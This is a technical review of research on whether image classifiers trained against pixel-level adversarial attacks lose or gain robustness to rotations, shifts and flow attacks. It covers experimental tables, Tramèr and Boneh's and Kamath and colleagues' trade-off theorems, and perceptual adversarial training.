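Random movements avoid this problem, but the results are mixed. After one random rotation and shift, the standard CIFAR-10 model retains 66% of its clean accuracy and the pixel-trained model retains 73%, which looks like a modest benefit. With random rotations alone, the standard model does slightly better, retaining 81% compared with 78% for the pixel-trained model.

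The study has one pixel-trained model each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and none for ImageNet, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. One counterexample is enough to show that pixel robustness does not imply spatial robustness, and the MNIST model is a clear one. The broader claim that the two are unrelated rests mostly on the CIFAR-10 results for shifts alone and rotations alone.

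### Later tests on CIFAR-10

Later studies also found that pixel training brings no benefit against rotations and shifts, but most of them found some harm.

Rowe and colleagues used the same limits of 30° and 3 pixels with a coarser grid of 300 movements. Their pixel-trained models used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the model when a pixel attack changes its output. The standard CIFAR-10 model kept 25.9% accuracy under the RT attack, while two pixel-trained models kept 15.5% and 18.5%. As shares of clean accuracy, these are about 28%, 18% and 22%. Pixel training therefore lowered accuracy under the RT attack, and the drop could be measured here because the standard model's accuracy was well above zero.

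Their MNIST results cannot confirm or refute the earlier fall, because the standard model already scored only 0.2% under the RT attack and had almost no room to fall. The pixel-trained models scored about 0.6%. The standard model in the earlier study scored 26.0% even though the attack used a finer grid, so the difference between the two standard models' scores probably comes from the networks.

Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, studied the question using a modified copy of CIFAR-10 whose pictures had been distorted with a pixel-trained classifier. The distortion is meant to ensure that only features that pixel attacks cannot easily change still indicate the label. Ordinary training on these pictures gives a network some robustness to weaker pixel attacks. If the same features also resisted movement, spatial robustness should rise too.

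Training on the modified pictures reduced spatial robustness. Under the 775-point grid, a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) kept 15.3% accuracy after training on normal pictures and 9.9% after training on the modified ones. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 94.8% to 84.8%, but the share of correctly classified pictures that survived the attack still dropped from 16% to 12%. The harm was larger for a network with a built-in module for straightening pictures, trained with random rotations and shifts. Its grid accuracy fell from 67.5% to 48.6%, and its share of survivors from 72% to 58%. These scores are more informative than the ResNet-50's because they are far from zero. However, the modified pictures look unnatural, and some of the harm may come from that rather than from pixel robustness itself.

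Wang and Horne also measured the success rates of both attacks as a network trained. PGD's rate rose slowly until clean accuracy reached about 80%, then levelled off. The spatial grid's rate stayed between 89% and 95% throughout. This fits the idea that the attacks exploit different features, though a rate that starts near 90% has little room to rise.

Sun and colleagues likewise report that RT robustness tends to fall as PGD training gets stronger, with some fluctuation, on three datasets.

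### ImageNet and vision transformers

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) includes a milder version of the missing ImageNet comparison, using rotations of up to 10° and no shifts. On ImageNet, the rotations reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 68.2%, and a pixel-trained one's from 62.4% to 51.0%. The paper also reports the same attack on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that were misclassified after rotation, with one figure for each model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

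| Dataset and network | Standard | Pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 7.6% | 9.5%, 10.5%, 13.3% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 19.9%, 29.8% |

All seven pixel-trained models lost a larger share than the standard model with the same architecture. The differences are small on CIFAR-10 and substantial on ImageNet.

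The attack used ten gradient steps to search for the worst angle, which probably missed some damaging rotations. When Wang and Horne tried 31 angles within the same 10°, a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 had 81.0% accuracy, whereas a different one had 88.1% under the gradient search. The search errors should be smaller than for the full RT attack because there is only one parameter and its range is narrow, but a grid search on the ImageNet models would be more convincing.

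The ImageNet result also need not mean that pixel robustness conflicts with rotation robustness in particular, because the same pixel-trained models were also more vulnerable to changes in brightness and contrast. A brightness attack broke 9.5% of the images that the standard model had classified correctly, compared with 14.6% and 22.8% for the pixel-trained models. A contrast attack broke 5.9%, compared with 10.8% and 19.0%. The model with the lowest clean accuracy did worst in every case. Perhaps pixel training leaves ImageNet models with smaller safety margins against most changes outside the pixel ball, including rotation. A defender of independence could accept that explanation, although it still means that pixel training reduces spatial robustness.

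This 2022 experiment appears to be the most recent direct comparison of standard and pixel-trained ImageNet models under rotation. Newer work on spatial robustness mostly compares architectures and large training sets. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), for example, studies vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. It reports that two ordinary transformers lose about 25% and 14% of their ImageNet accuracy under the worst cyclic shift of up to six pixels. Shifman and Weiss found that the worst realistic shift of up to nine pixels changes the predicted class of about 16% of pictures for DINOv2, a large model pretrained on unlabelled images, and about 35% for open-CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions. Modern models thus remain vulnerable to movement, but neither study includes pixel-trained counterparts, so how pixel training affects a transformer's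 resistance to rotations and shifts is still an open question.

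## The case that they conflict

Most of the later comparisons found that pixel training lowers spatial robustness, which would not happen if the two were independent. Tramèr and Boneh propose that this happens because a classifier has to rely on features that small noise cannot change to resist pixel attacks, and a spatial attack may be able to hide those features. They prove that this happens in a simplified statistical model. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues prove a related result in *Can we have it all?* (2021) and report experiments in which one kind of robustness falls as the other rises.

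### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh's model has two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A picture is a grid of $d+1$ numbers. One of them is a strong feature, $x_0$, and the other $d$ are weak:

$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\, 1/\alpha^2), \qquad x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1) \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,d, \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$$

$\mathcal{N}(m, v)$ is the normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. In their numerical example, Tramèr and Boneh use $\alpha = 2$ and $d \ge 200$. With $d = 200$, the strong feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign gives the correct label 97.7% of the time. A weak feature averages only 0.14 or −0.14, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is correct 56% of the time. But the sign of the sum of the 200 weak features is also correct 97.7% of the time,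 because most of the noise cancels.

The pixel attacker may change every number by up to $2\eta$, here 0.28. That is exactly enough to move the mean of each weak feature from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$, the mean it has in pictures of the other class. A classifier that adds up the weak features is then wrong 97.7% of the time. The mean of the strong feature only drops from 1 to 0.72, and a classifier that uses only this feature is still right about 92% of the time. Resisting the pixel attack therefore means relying on the strong feature.

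All the weak features have the same distribution, so swapping them makes no difference. A rotation or shift helps the attacker only by moving the strong feature. Tramèr and Boneh therefore model the RT attack as moving the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $7 \times 7 = 49$ positions.

When the strong feature moves away, a weak one takes its place. The attacker can choose among 48 weak features, each with a 44% chance of having the wrong sign, so a suitable one is almost always available. A classifier that uses only the strong feature's usual position then misclassifies nearly every picture. It can't easily search for the strong feature either, because that feature usually has a value near 1 or −1, and about a third of the weak features are at least that far from zero.

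The safe response to the spatial attack is a classifier that ignores all 49 places and adds up the other 152 features. It gives the right answer about 96% of the time. But those features are all weak, so the pixel attack makes the classifier wrong 96% of the time.

### No classifier can do well against both

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 covers every possible classifier $f$ for this model, including ones that combine the features in more complicated ways. If $R_\infty(f)$ is its error rate under the pixel attack and $R_{RT}(f)$ its error rate under the spatial attack, then

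$$\frac{R_\infty(f) + R_{RT}(f)}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

The last term is a shortfall that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$ when the attacker has more places to choose from. So when $N$ is large, no classifier can do much better than one that outputs "+1" for every picture, which has an average error of exactly 1/2.

The proof constructs two attacked pictures that look almost the same but have opposite labels. In the first, the true class is −1 and the pixel attacker has flipped the weak features, so the strong feature points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. In the second, the true class is +1, and the spatial attacker has hidden the strong feature among the other 48 and replaced it with a weak feature whose value happens to be near −1. This picture also seems to have a strong feature pointing to −1 and weak ones pointing to +1. Whichever label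 a classifier gives such a picture, it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

The two pictures differ slightly because the original strong feature is still somewhere among the 49 places. It leaves a statistical trace that gets harder to detect as $N$ grows, which is where the $1/\sqrt{N}$ term comes from.

The theorem does not give the constant that multiplies $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 1/7 for $N = 49$, so Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound numerically from 100,000 samples. They found that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks. Two separate classifiers, each built for one attack, can both keep their error below 10%. The bound limits the sum of a single classifier's two robust accuracies to about 115%, so a classifier with 92% accuracy under the pixel attack could have at most 23% under the spatial attack. If the gap between the bound and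 50% scaled exactly with $1/\sqrt{N}$, the bound for shifts of one pixel ($N = 9$) would be roughly 32%, so the conflict should be milder for smaller movements.

### Real pictures have more than one strong feature

Tramèr and Boneh note that their distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in practice. Their images are less realistic than their treatment of movement, because a single pixel holds all the noise-resistant information.

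Suppose instead that the strong feature fills a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, all with the same value. After any shift of up to 3 pixels, the patch still covers its original centre. A classifier that uses only the pixel there is right 97.7% of the time under the spatial attack and about 92% of the time under the pixel attack. This small amount of redundancy removes the conflict. Most objects in photographs are much more redundant, since the body of a truck or the outline of a horse covers hundreds of pixels.

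A real network has also exceeded the limit that the theorem sets for the model. An average error of at least 42.5% means an average robust accuracy of at most 57.5%, but a CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against both attacks averaged 73.0%. The comparison is loose, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes and its pixel limit has no exact counterpart in the model. But guessing is harder with ten classes than with two, which makes 73.0% a stronger result. The theorem shows how a conflict can arise, and the same mechanism may affect pictures whose label depends on a small detail. It does not show that the two kinds of robustness exclude each other in photographs.

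### A second theorem, with the movement reversed

Kamath and colleagues define spatial robustness as accuracy after a random movement, which is a milder test than a search for the worst one. In their model the strong feature stays in place while the weak ones move, like the pixels around the centre of a turning picture. The strong feature equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The weak features follow a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs, $c_1, \dots, c_d$, with

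$$x_t \sim \mathcal{N}(2c_t y/\sqrt{d},\, 1)$$

Moving an image shifts its weak features cyclically. Kamath and colleagues choose a pattern whose shifted versions differ from one another in at least 3/8 of their positions. For a suitable $p$ close to 1/2, the best classifier for unmoved images is then at least 97% accurate on those images but at most 85% accurate on moved ones.

Their theorem has one part for classifiers that resist pixel attacks and one for classifiers that resist movement, but both parts follow from a single inequality. If $A_P$ is accuracy under the pixel attack and $A_M$ is accuracy after a random movement,

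$$A_P \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\, A_M$$

With $p = 0.6$, a classifier that is right on 90% of moved pictures can be right on at most 40% under the pixel attack. The size of this conflict depends heavily on $p$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has accuracy $p$ under both attacks, because the movement leaves that feature in place and small noise cannot flip it. At $p = 0.95$ this classifier reaches 95% on both, so there is hardly any conflict. The theorem therefore describes a serious conflict only when the noise-resistant information predicts the label poorly.

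It is also unclear how much the theorem has to do with movement. The proof, in the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, applies a known trade-off between ordinary accuracy and pixel robustness to the moved pictures. The same inequality holds if $A_M$ is replaced by accuracy on unmoved pictures. Kamath and colleagues answer that their result cannot simply follow from the older one, since a classifier with 97% accuracy on unmoved pictures may have only 85% on moved ones. This shows that ordinary accuracy does not guarantee spatial robustness, but not that spatial robustness requires a further loss of pixel robustness. In the supplement, Kamath and colleagues also acknowledge a gap between the theorem and the gradual decline they saw in experiments.

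### Wider rotations and larger pixel limits

In the first set of experiments, Kamath and colleagues trained networks on randomly rotated pictures, widening the range in steps of 30° from no rotation to 180° in either direction. They ran PGD on unrotated test pictures and counted the predictions that stayed the same. Networks trained on wider ranges kept fewer of their predictions. With a pixel limit of 2/255, a CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations of up to 60° kept more than 10% of its predictions, and one trained on rotations of up to 180° kept fewer.

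The same trend appeared with random shifts and with combined rotations and shifts. It also appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels, 200 classes). Networks that apply several rotated copies of each filter, which builds in some robustness to rotation, showed it too.

Rowe and colleagues tested at a pixel limit of about 8/255, where their standard network already had 0% accuracy, so their test could not have detected such harm. At smaller limits, a standard network keeps some accuracy, and Kamath and colleagues found that training on movements reduces it.

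They also measured the average distance from test pictures to the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. They used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that fools a network. On MNIST, the average distance fell from about 5 without rotations to below 4 with rotations of up to 180°. Accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.3 fell from about 65% to 20%. The 65% is surprisingly high, since a standard MNIST network in Tramèr and Boneh's tests had 0% accuracy at the same nominal limit. The attack may have been weaker, or the limit may refer to rescaled pixel values. The decline is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages may not carry over to other studies.

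A shorter distance to the boundary makes a network more vulnerable to many kinds of change. The shorter distance may simply result from a harder task, because a network that has to recognise a truck at every angle has less capacity left for separating trucks from cars. On CIFAR-10, training with rotations of up to 180° also lowered accuracy on unattacked, upright pictures from 92.9% to 85.0%.

In the second set of experiments, Kamath and colleagues trained networks against PGD with growing pixel limits, up to 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. With each increase, fewer of the networks' predictions stayed the same after a random rotation or shift. Training with TRADES gave the same result on CIFAR-10.

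The accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 are less clear. In the table, "pixel" is accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and "rotation" is accuracy after one random rotation of up to 180°. VGG16 and ResNet18 are common convolutional networks.

| Training | VGG16 clean | VGG16 pixel | VGG16 rotation | ResNet18 clean | ResNet18 pixel | ResNet18 rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 35.4% |
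| Rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% | 87.0% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| Pixel attacks | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% | 83.7% | 47.7% | 33.5% |
| Both at once | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% | 65.3% | 38.0% | 64.5% |
| Both, as a curriculum | 65.0% | 36.0% | 61.4% | 71.3% | 38.8% | 68.7% |

Pixel training lowered rotation accuracy by 0.9 points for VGG16 and 1.9 points for ResNet18, while lowering clean accuracy by more than 10 points for both. As a share of clean accuracy, rotation accuracy rose slightly, from 37% to 41% for VGG16. These results are no evidence of conflict over the widest range of angles. But most angles in that range are far from anything in ordinary training pictures, and both networks do badly on them, so a decline over smaller angles could easily go unnoticed in the average.

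### Training for both

The clearest drop in accuracy appears when one network is trained to resist both kinds of attack. VGG16 trained against both at once had 32.8% accuracy under pixel attacks, 12 points lower than with pixel training alone. Its accuracy under rotation attacks was 53.7%, 30 points lower than with rotation training alone.

Most of this loss is a loss of ordinary accuracy. The VGG16 trained for both got 54.6% of clean pictures right, compared with 80.1% for the pixel-trained one. Under pixel attack, it kept 60% of its clean accuracy, and the pixel-trained network kept 56%. For ResNet18 the two shares were 58% and 57%. Learning rotations therefore reduced the number of pictures the network could recognise, without making those pictures easier to attack. This looks more like the effect of a hard task than of two defences undoing each other.

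The order of training also matters. When Kamath and colleagues took a VGG16 trained against pixel attacks and continued with ordinary training on rotated pictures, its accuracy under pixel attacks fell to 0.0%. When they started with rotations and continued with pixel attacks on upright pictures, accuracy on rotated pictures fell back to 33.2%. Neural networks often forget a task once training on it stops, so these losses do not mean that the two kinds of robustness are incompatible.

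Kamath and colleagues therefore tried a curriculum, which they call CuSP. The network always trains on pictures that have been randomly rotated and then attacked with PGD, but the difficulty grows over time. In one version, the rotation range grows from 120° to 150° to 180°, and the pixel limit from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. Each increase coincides with a drop in the learning rate, the size of the training steps.

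For VGG16, this curriculum beat training against both attacks at once by 3.2 points in pixel accuracy, 7.7 points in rotation accuracy and 10.4 points in clean accuracy. Starting it from a network already trained on rotations did slightly better, at 37.2% pixel accuracy and 63.0% rotation accuracy. Increasing only the pixel limit produced most of the gain in rotation accuracy, while increasing only the rotation range produced most of the gain in pixel accuracy.

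The earlier network could be improved on both measures, so part of the apparent conflict came from how it was trained. Architecture mattered even more. Replacing VGG16 with ResNet18, without any curriculum, raised pixel accuracy by 5.2 points and rotation accuracy by 10.8. The curriculum added less to ResNet18, raising pixel accuracy by 0.8 points and rotation accuracy by 4.1.

The best curriculum networks were still well below the specialised ones, by about 8 points in pixel accuracy and 21 in rotation accuracy for VGG16. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, but the experiments used two fairly small networks trained on 40,000 pictures, so they cannot show how much of it is due to those limits.

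### Pixel training and RT accuracy in four studies

If pixel robustness and spatial robustness conflict, pixel training should reduce accuracy under the RT attack. Four studies measured this on CIFAR-10. Two found a decrease and two found an increase.

| Study | Standard | Pixel-trained | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | 2.8% | 6.0% | Grid of 775 movements, up to 30° and 3 pixels |
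| Tramèr and Boneh | 5.9% | About 9% | Exhaustive grid, up to 30° and 3 pixels |
| Rowe and colleagues | 25.9% | 15.5%, 18.5% | Grid of 300 movements, up to 30° and 3 pixels |
| Sun and colleagues | 57.3% | 18.9% | Gradient search over six parameters, averaged over attack strengths |

Tramèr and Boneh's pixel-trained network had 71.0% accuracy under the pixel attack and averaged 40.0% over the pixel and RT attacks. The figure of about 9% for its RT accuracy is calculated from these numbers as $2 \times 40.0 - 71.0 = 9.0\%$.

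The two studies that found an increase in accuracy are also the two where the standard network had almost no accuracy to lose. This explains why accuracy did not fall, but not why it rose. The increase in Engstrom and colleagues' study is too small to be reliable. In Tramèr and Boneh's test of 1,000 pictures, about 90 were still classified correctly under attack, compared with 59 for the standard network. That difference is probably more than sampling error, but because the study compared only one network of each kind, it could still be ordinary variation between training runs.

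A grid search counts a picture as an error if the network misclassifies it under any movement, so accuracy depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Two networks could both be right on 60% of all combinations of picture and movement and still get very different scores. If one makes mistakes on 40% of the movements for every picture, its accuracy under the grid search is zero. If the other gets 60% of the pictures right under every movement and the rest wrong under every movement, its accuracy is 60%. Pixel training might concentrate mistakes on fewer pictures, as in the second network, because it discourages abrupt changes in a network's output. That would fit the results of Engstrom and colleagues, whose pixel-trained network was slightly worse after a single random movement but better under the full grid. None of the four studies tested this explanation.

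Engstrom and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks ranked in opposite orders under a gradient search and a grid search. This casts doubt on the steep fall that Sun and colleagues report, since they also used gradients. Sun and colleagues' standard network scored 57.3%, close to the 62.7% that Engstrom and colleagues found with a gradient search and far above what they found with a grid search. A gradient search may miss more failures in a standard network than in a pixel-trained one, which would make pixel training look more harmful than it is.

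A weak search cannot explain why Rowe and colleagues' results differ from those of the first two studies. Rowe and colleagues' grid tries 300 movements, while ten random ones were enough to reduce the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' standard network to 20.1%. Rowe and colleagues' standard network kept 25.9% accuracy under a much more thorough search, probably because it was more robust to begin with or because the program moved the pictures slightly differently.

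Three of the studies use the same rotations and shifts, but Sun and colleagues allow any affine transformation, which can also stretch, shrink or slant the picture. On CIFAR-10 they let each of the six parameters change by up to 1.0, which is enough to rotate the picture a quarter turn or to shrink the sampling grid to a single point, filling the picture with one colour. In practice they control the attack's strength through the number of gradient steps. Some of the 38-point drop may therefore come from stretching or slanting, so it is weak evidence of how a pixel-trained network handles a 30° rotation.

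Tramèr and Boneh trained against pixel attacks with a limit of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and clean accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 92.0%. If spatial robustness declines gradually as the pixel limit grows, as Kamath and colleagues found, this milder training should also reduce spatial robustness less than training at the usual limit.

Rowe and colleagues' comparison is the most informative of the four because it combines a grid search with a standard network that had room to get better or worse. It supports a moderate conflict, with a loss of 7 to 10 points. But of their two pixel-trained networks, the one with higher accuracy under PGD (56.6% against 54.1%) also had higher accuracy under the RT attack (18.5% against 15.5%), so the comparison doesn't show that more pixel robustness always means less spatial robustness. Other researchers had trained the more accurate network, so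 the difference could also come from other details of the training.

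## The case that they partly overlap

The evidence that pixel and spatial robustness conflict comes almost entirely from movements of the whole picture, such as rotations and shifts. Pixel training usually raises accuracy against flow attacks, sometimes by more than 50 points. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that pixel robustness goes together with robustness to flows but conflicts with robustness to rotations and shifts.

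### Flow scores rise while RT scores fall

Sun and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of objects in 256 categories. On each dataset they trained several networks against PGD, using more PGD steps for each successive network. They attacked the networks with flows and with their affine version of the RT attack. As the number of PGD steps in training rose, accuracy under flow attacks rose steadily on all three datasets. Accuracy under RT attacks tended to fall, though not steadily.

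They also compared a standard network with one pixel-trained network on each dataset. Each score in the table is an average over four attack strengths, which they set by the number of attack steps.

| Dataset | Attack | Standard | Pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixel | 29.4% | 98.4% |
| MNIST | Flow | 14.4% | 38.2% |
| MNIST | RT | 16.7% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel | 0.8% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flow | 9.3% | 72.3% |
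| CIFAR-10 | RT | 57.3% | 18.9% |
| Caltech-256 | Pixel | 4.7% | 82.4% |
| Caltech-256 | Flow | 34.6% | 88.0% |
| Caltech-256 | RT | 49.7% | 21.7% |

The scores appear to count only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, so they don't reflect any clean accuracy lost in training. Another of their CIFAR-10 networks has a flow score of 82.5% but a clean accuracy of only 56.4%, so it gets about 47% of all test images right under flow attacks.

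The rise under flow attacks is large on every dataset, but the fall under RT attacks is less certain. On MNIST it is only 4 points, measured on one network of each kind. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's 57.3% is probably much too high, because Sun and colleagues used gradients to search for damaging movements. They also trained a network on an integrated attack, which adds a flow to a movement of the whole picture and follows the gradient for both at once. That network scored 41.0% under RT attacks, 16 points below the standard network. Training on moved pictures should make a network better at handling movement, so the search probably missed many of the standard network's failures.

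On Caltech-256, the same training raised the RT score from 49.7% to 65.0%, as one would expect. The fall to 21.7% after pixel training is more believable on this dataset. It also agrees with the ImageNet results of Hsiung and colleagues, where small rotations made pixel-trained networks misclassify a larger share of images than a standard network did.

### Sparse and dense saliency maps

Sun and colleagues explain the two trends by which pixels a network's answer depends on. They computed saliency maps, which show how strongly the score for the correct class responds to a small change in each pixel. A single gradient is noisy, so they averaged it over $n = 100$ copies of the picture with random noise $q_i$ added:

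$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f_y(x + q_i)$$

Here $f_y$ is the network's score for the correct label $y$.

On Caltech-256, the map of a pixel-trained network is sparse, with large values at relatively few pixels, mostly along the outlines of objects. The map of a flow-trained network is noisier, but its extreme values are also near outlines, such as the edge between a horse and the background. An RT-trained network has a dense map, with values spread smoothly over much of the picture. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a network has to use more pixel locations because the object may appear in any of them. On this account, pixel training helps against flows because pixel-trained and flow-trained networks both rely on outlines, and it hurts against rotations because resisting them requires a dense map.

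To check this on the whole test set, they subtracted one network's map from another's and measured the skewness (lopsidedness) of the distribution of differences. The results fit the description, with pixel-trained and flow-trained networks having sparser maps than a standard network and RT-trained networks having denser ones.

Skewness can show that a saliency map is sparse, but not that its large values follow the shape of the object. The evidence for shape comes from looking at a few randomly chosen pictures. Saliency measures the effect of tiny pixel changes, so it is relevant to small flows, which mostly change pixels at edges, but much less relevant to a 30° rotation.

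Sun and colleagues call the trade-off between pixel and RT robustness "fundamental" because the maps differ so much. I don't think this follows. Each map comes from a network trained against only one kind of attack, so the differences show that separate training leads to different networks. A single network might still be able to resist both attacks.

Sun and colleagues' own defence, Pareto adversarial training, is some evidence that it could. It trains on a weighted sum of four losses: the clean loss $L_0$ and the losses under pixel, flow and RT attacks, $L_1$ to $L_3$. At every training step it chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ that keep the weighted losses as close together as possible:

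$$\min_\alpha \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_i L_i - \alpha_j L_j)^2\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{3}\alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}[L_i] = r, \quad \sum_{i=0}^{3}\alpha_i = 1, \quad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

A larger $r$ puts more weight on the attacks. On CIFAR-10 the resulting network scored 51.7% under pixel attacks, 80.4% under flows and 66.4% under RT attacks. Compared with the pixel-trained network, it lost 19 points under pixel attacks and gained 47 under RT attacks. Training on a simple average of the losses did almost as well (49.7%, 79.9% and 65.0%), so most of the benefit comes from training on all the attacks rather than from the choice of weights. The RT scores again depend on a gradient search, but the network has considerable robustness to both pixel and spatial attacks.

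### How far each pixel may move

*Joint Adversarial Training* also reports that pixel training helps against flows, but with a less favourable score. With flows limited to 0.3 pixels, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 0.1% for a standard network, 45.6% for a pixel-trained one and 70.8% for a flow-trained one. Pixel training also raised accuracy against flows from 0.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 7.3% to 76.7% on SVHN. But the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy kept falling as the flow limit rose towards one pixel.

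The paper concludes that the two kinds of attack share a common subspace "at least in part", but accuracy figures alone cannot establish that. A network whose output is less sensitive to all small changes to its input would also do better against both attacks, even if the attacks used unrelated directions.

Under the flow attack, the pixel-trained network in *Joint Adversarial Training* still correctly classifies about 53% of the images it gets right without an attack, compared with 72% for Sun and colleagues' network. The size of the flows may explain much of this difference. Sun and colleagues set a nominal limit of 0.3, but in different units from *Joint Adversarial Training*, and their attack takes too few steps to reach it. On CIFAR-10, their strongest attack takes 15 steps, each changing a displacement by 0.001. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the picture, as in the spatial transformer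 networks they build on, this attack can move a pixel at most 0.24 pixels horizontally and 0.24 vertically. The weakest attack, with three steps, can move it about 0.05 pixels in each direction.

This calculation assumes the search starts from the unmoved picture. A random start anywhere within the nominal limit would displace pixels by up to 15% of the picture's width, and a network would be very unlikely to score 88% on the resulting pictures.

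On Caltech-256 the steps are a hundred times smaller. For a picture 224 pixels wide, a common input size for this type of network, the strongest attack moves each pixel by at most 0.017 pixels in each direction. With bilinear interpolation, a displacement of $s$ in both directions changes a colour value by at most

$$1 - (1-s)^2 \approx 0.033 \quad\text{for } s = 0.017$$

The pixel limit in training was 0.031, so the flows at the three weaker settings lie entirely inside the pixel ball, and those at the strongest setting can leave it only slightly, at the sharpest corners. The flow attack on Caltech-256 is nearly a special case of the pixel attack used in training. Its score of 88.0% is therefore unsurprising and provides little evidence about flows large enough to leave the ball.

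The same explanation cannot account for everything on CIFAR-10, where a displacement of 0.24 pixels in both directions can change a value by up to 0.42. On MNIST, the steps are larger still and pixels can move by up to 2.8 pixels each way. The pixel-trained MNIST network scored only 38.2% under flows, the lowest of the three.

Experiments with larger flows showed much less overlap. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) and *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) tested CIFAR-10 networks against a version of Xiao and colleagues' flow attack with a limit of 0.05. That would be 0.8 pixels if the coordinates run from −1 to 1. The next table gives results for networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, again as shares of the images they classify correctly without an attack.

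| Study | Largest displacement | Standard | Pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 0.05 to 0.24 pixels each way | 9% | 72% |
| *Joint Adversarial Training* | 0.3 pixels | 0.1% | 53% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | About 0.8 pixels | 0% | 6% |
| Dai and colleagues | About 0.8 pixels | Not reported | 7%, 17% |

The studies used different networks and searches, so displacement may not be the only cause. But *Joint Adversarial Training* found the same decline in a single network when only the displacement limit changed. Pixel training seems to give good protection against flows of a small fraction of a pixel but little against flows approaching a whole pixel.

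Whether the overlap counts as large then depends on which flow limit is a fair match for a given pixel limit. Laidlaw and colleagues matched them by how visible the changes are. They showed people an original and an attacked ImageNet picture for one second each, with a quarter-second blank in between, and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "different" for 11% of pairs with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 and 17% with a flow limit of 0.05. (They did so for 4% of identical pairs.)

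At these limits, on 100 ImageNet classes, an $\ell_\infty$-trained network had 55.7% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 4.6% under flows. An $\ell_2$-trained network had 41.0% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks and 22.8% under flows. So when flows are about as visible as the pixel changes, pixel training protects against them only in part, and the amount of protection depends on the norm used in training.

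Which norm is better also varies between studies. Dai and colleagues found the opposite order on ImageNette, an easier set of ten ImageNet classes. Their $\ell_\infty$-trained network had 61.3% accuracy under flows, and their $\ell_2$-trained network had 10.7%. The order may differ because their $\ell_2$ attack was weaker, with a limit of only 1, while Laidlaw and colleagues tested at about 4.7.

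### Training on perceptual distance

If pixel norms are a poor way to compare a flow with a pixel change, a different measure of distance might cover both. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares what two pictures produce inside a neural network:

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of the network's internal values, rescaled so that each layer contributes comparably. Across seven kinds of attack, LPIPS distance correlated strongly with how often people noticed the change ($r = 0.94$). LPIPS gives similar sizes to flows and pixel changes that look about equally strong, while pixel norms give them very different sizes.

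Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS limit instead of a pixel limit. It never uses the standard pixel or flow attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two versions on CIFAR-10, one that measures distance with the network being trained and one that uses a separate AlexNet.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack | Flow attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
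| $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| $\ell_2$ attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Flow attacks | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| LPIPS, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% |

Both LPIPS networks resist pixel attacks and flows to a useful degree, so a network can develop both kinds of robustness together without training on either attack directly. Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training, the LPIPS networks lose about 20 points of $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, and the AlexNet version also loses 15 points of clean accuracy.

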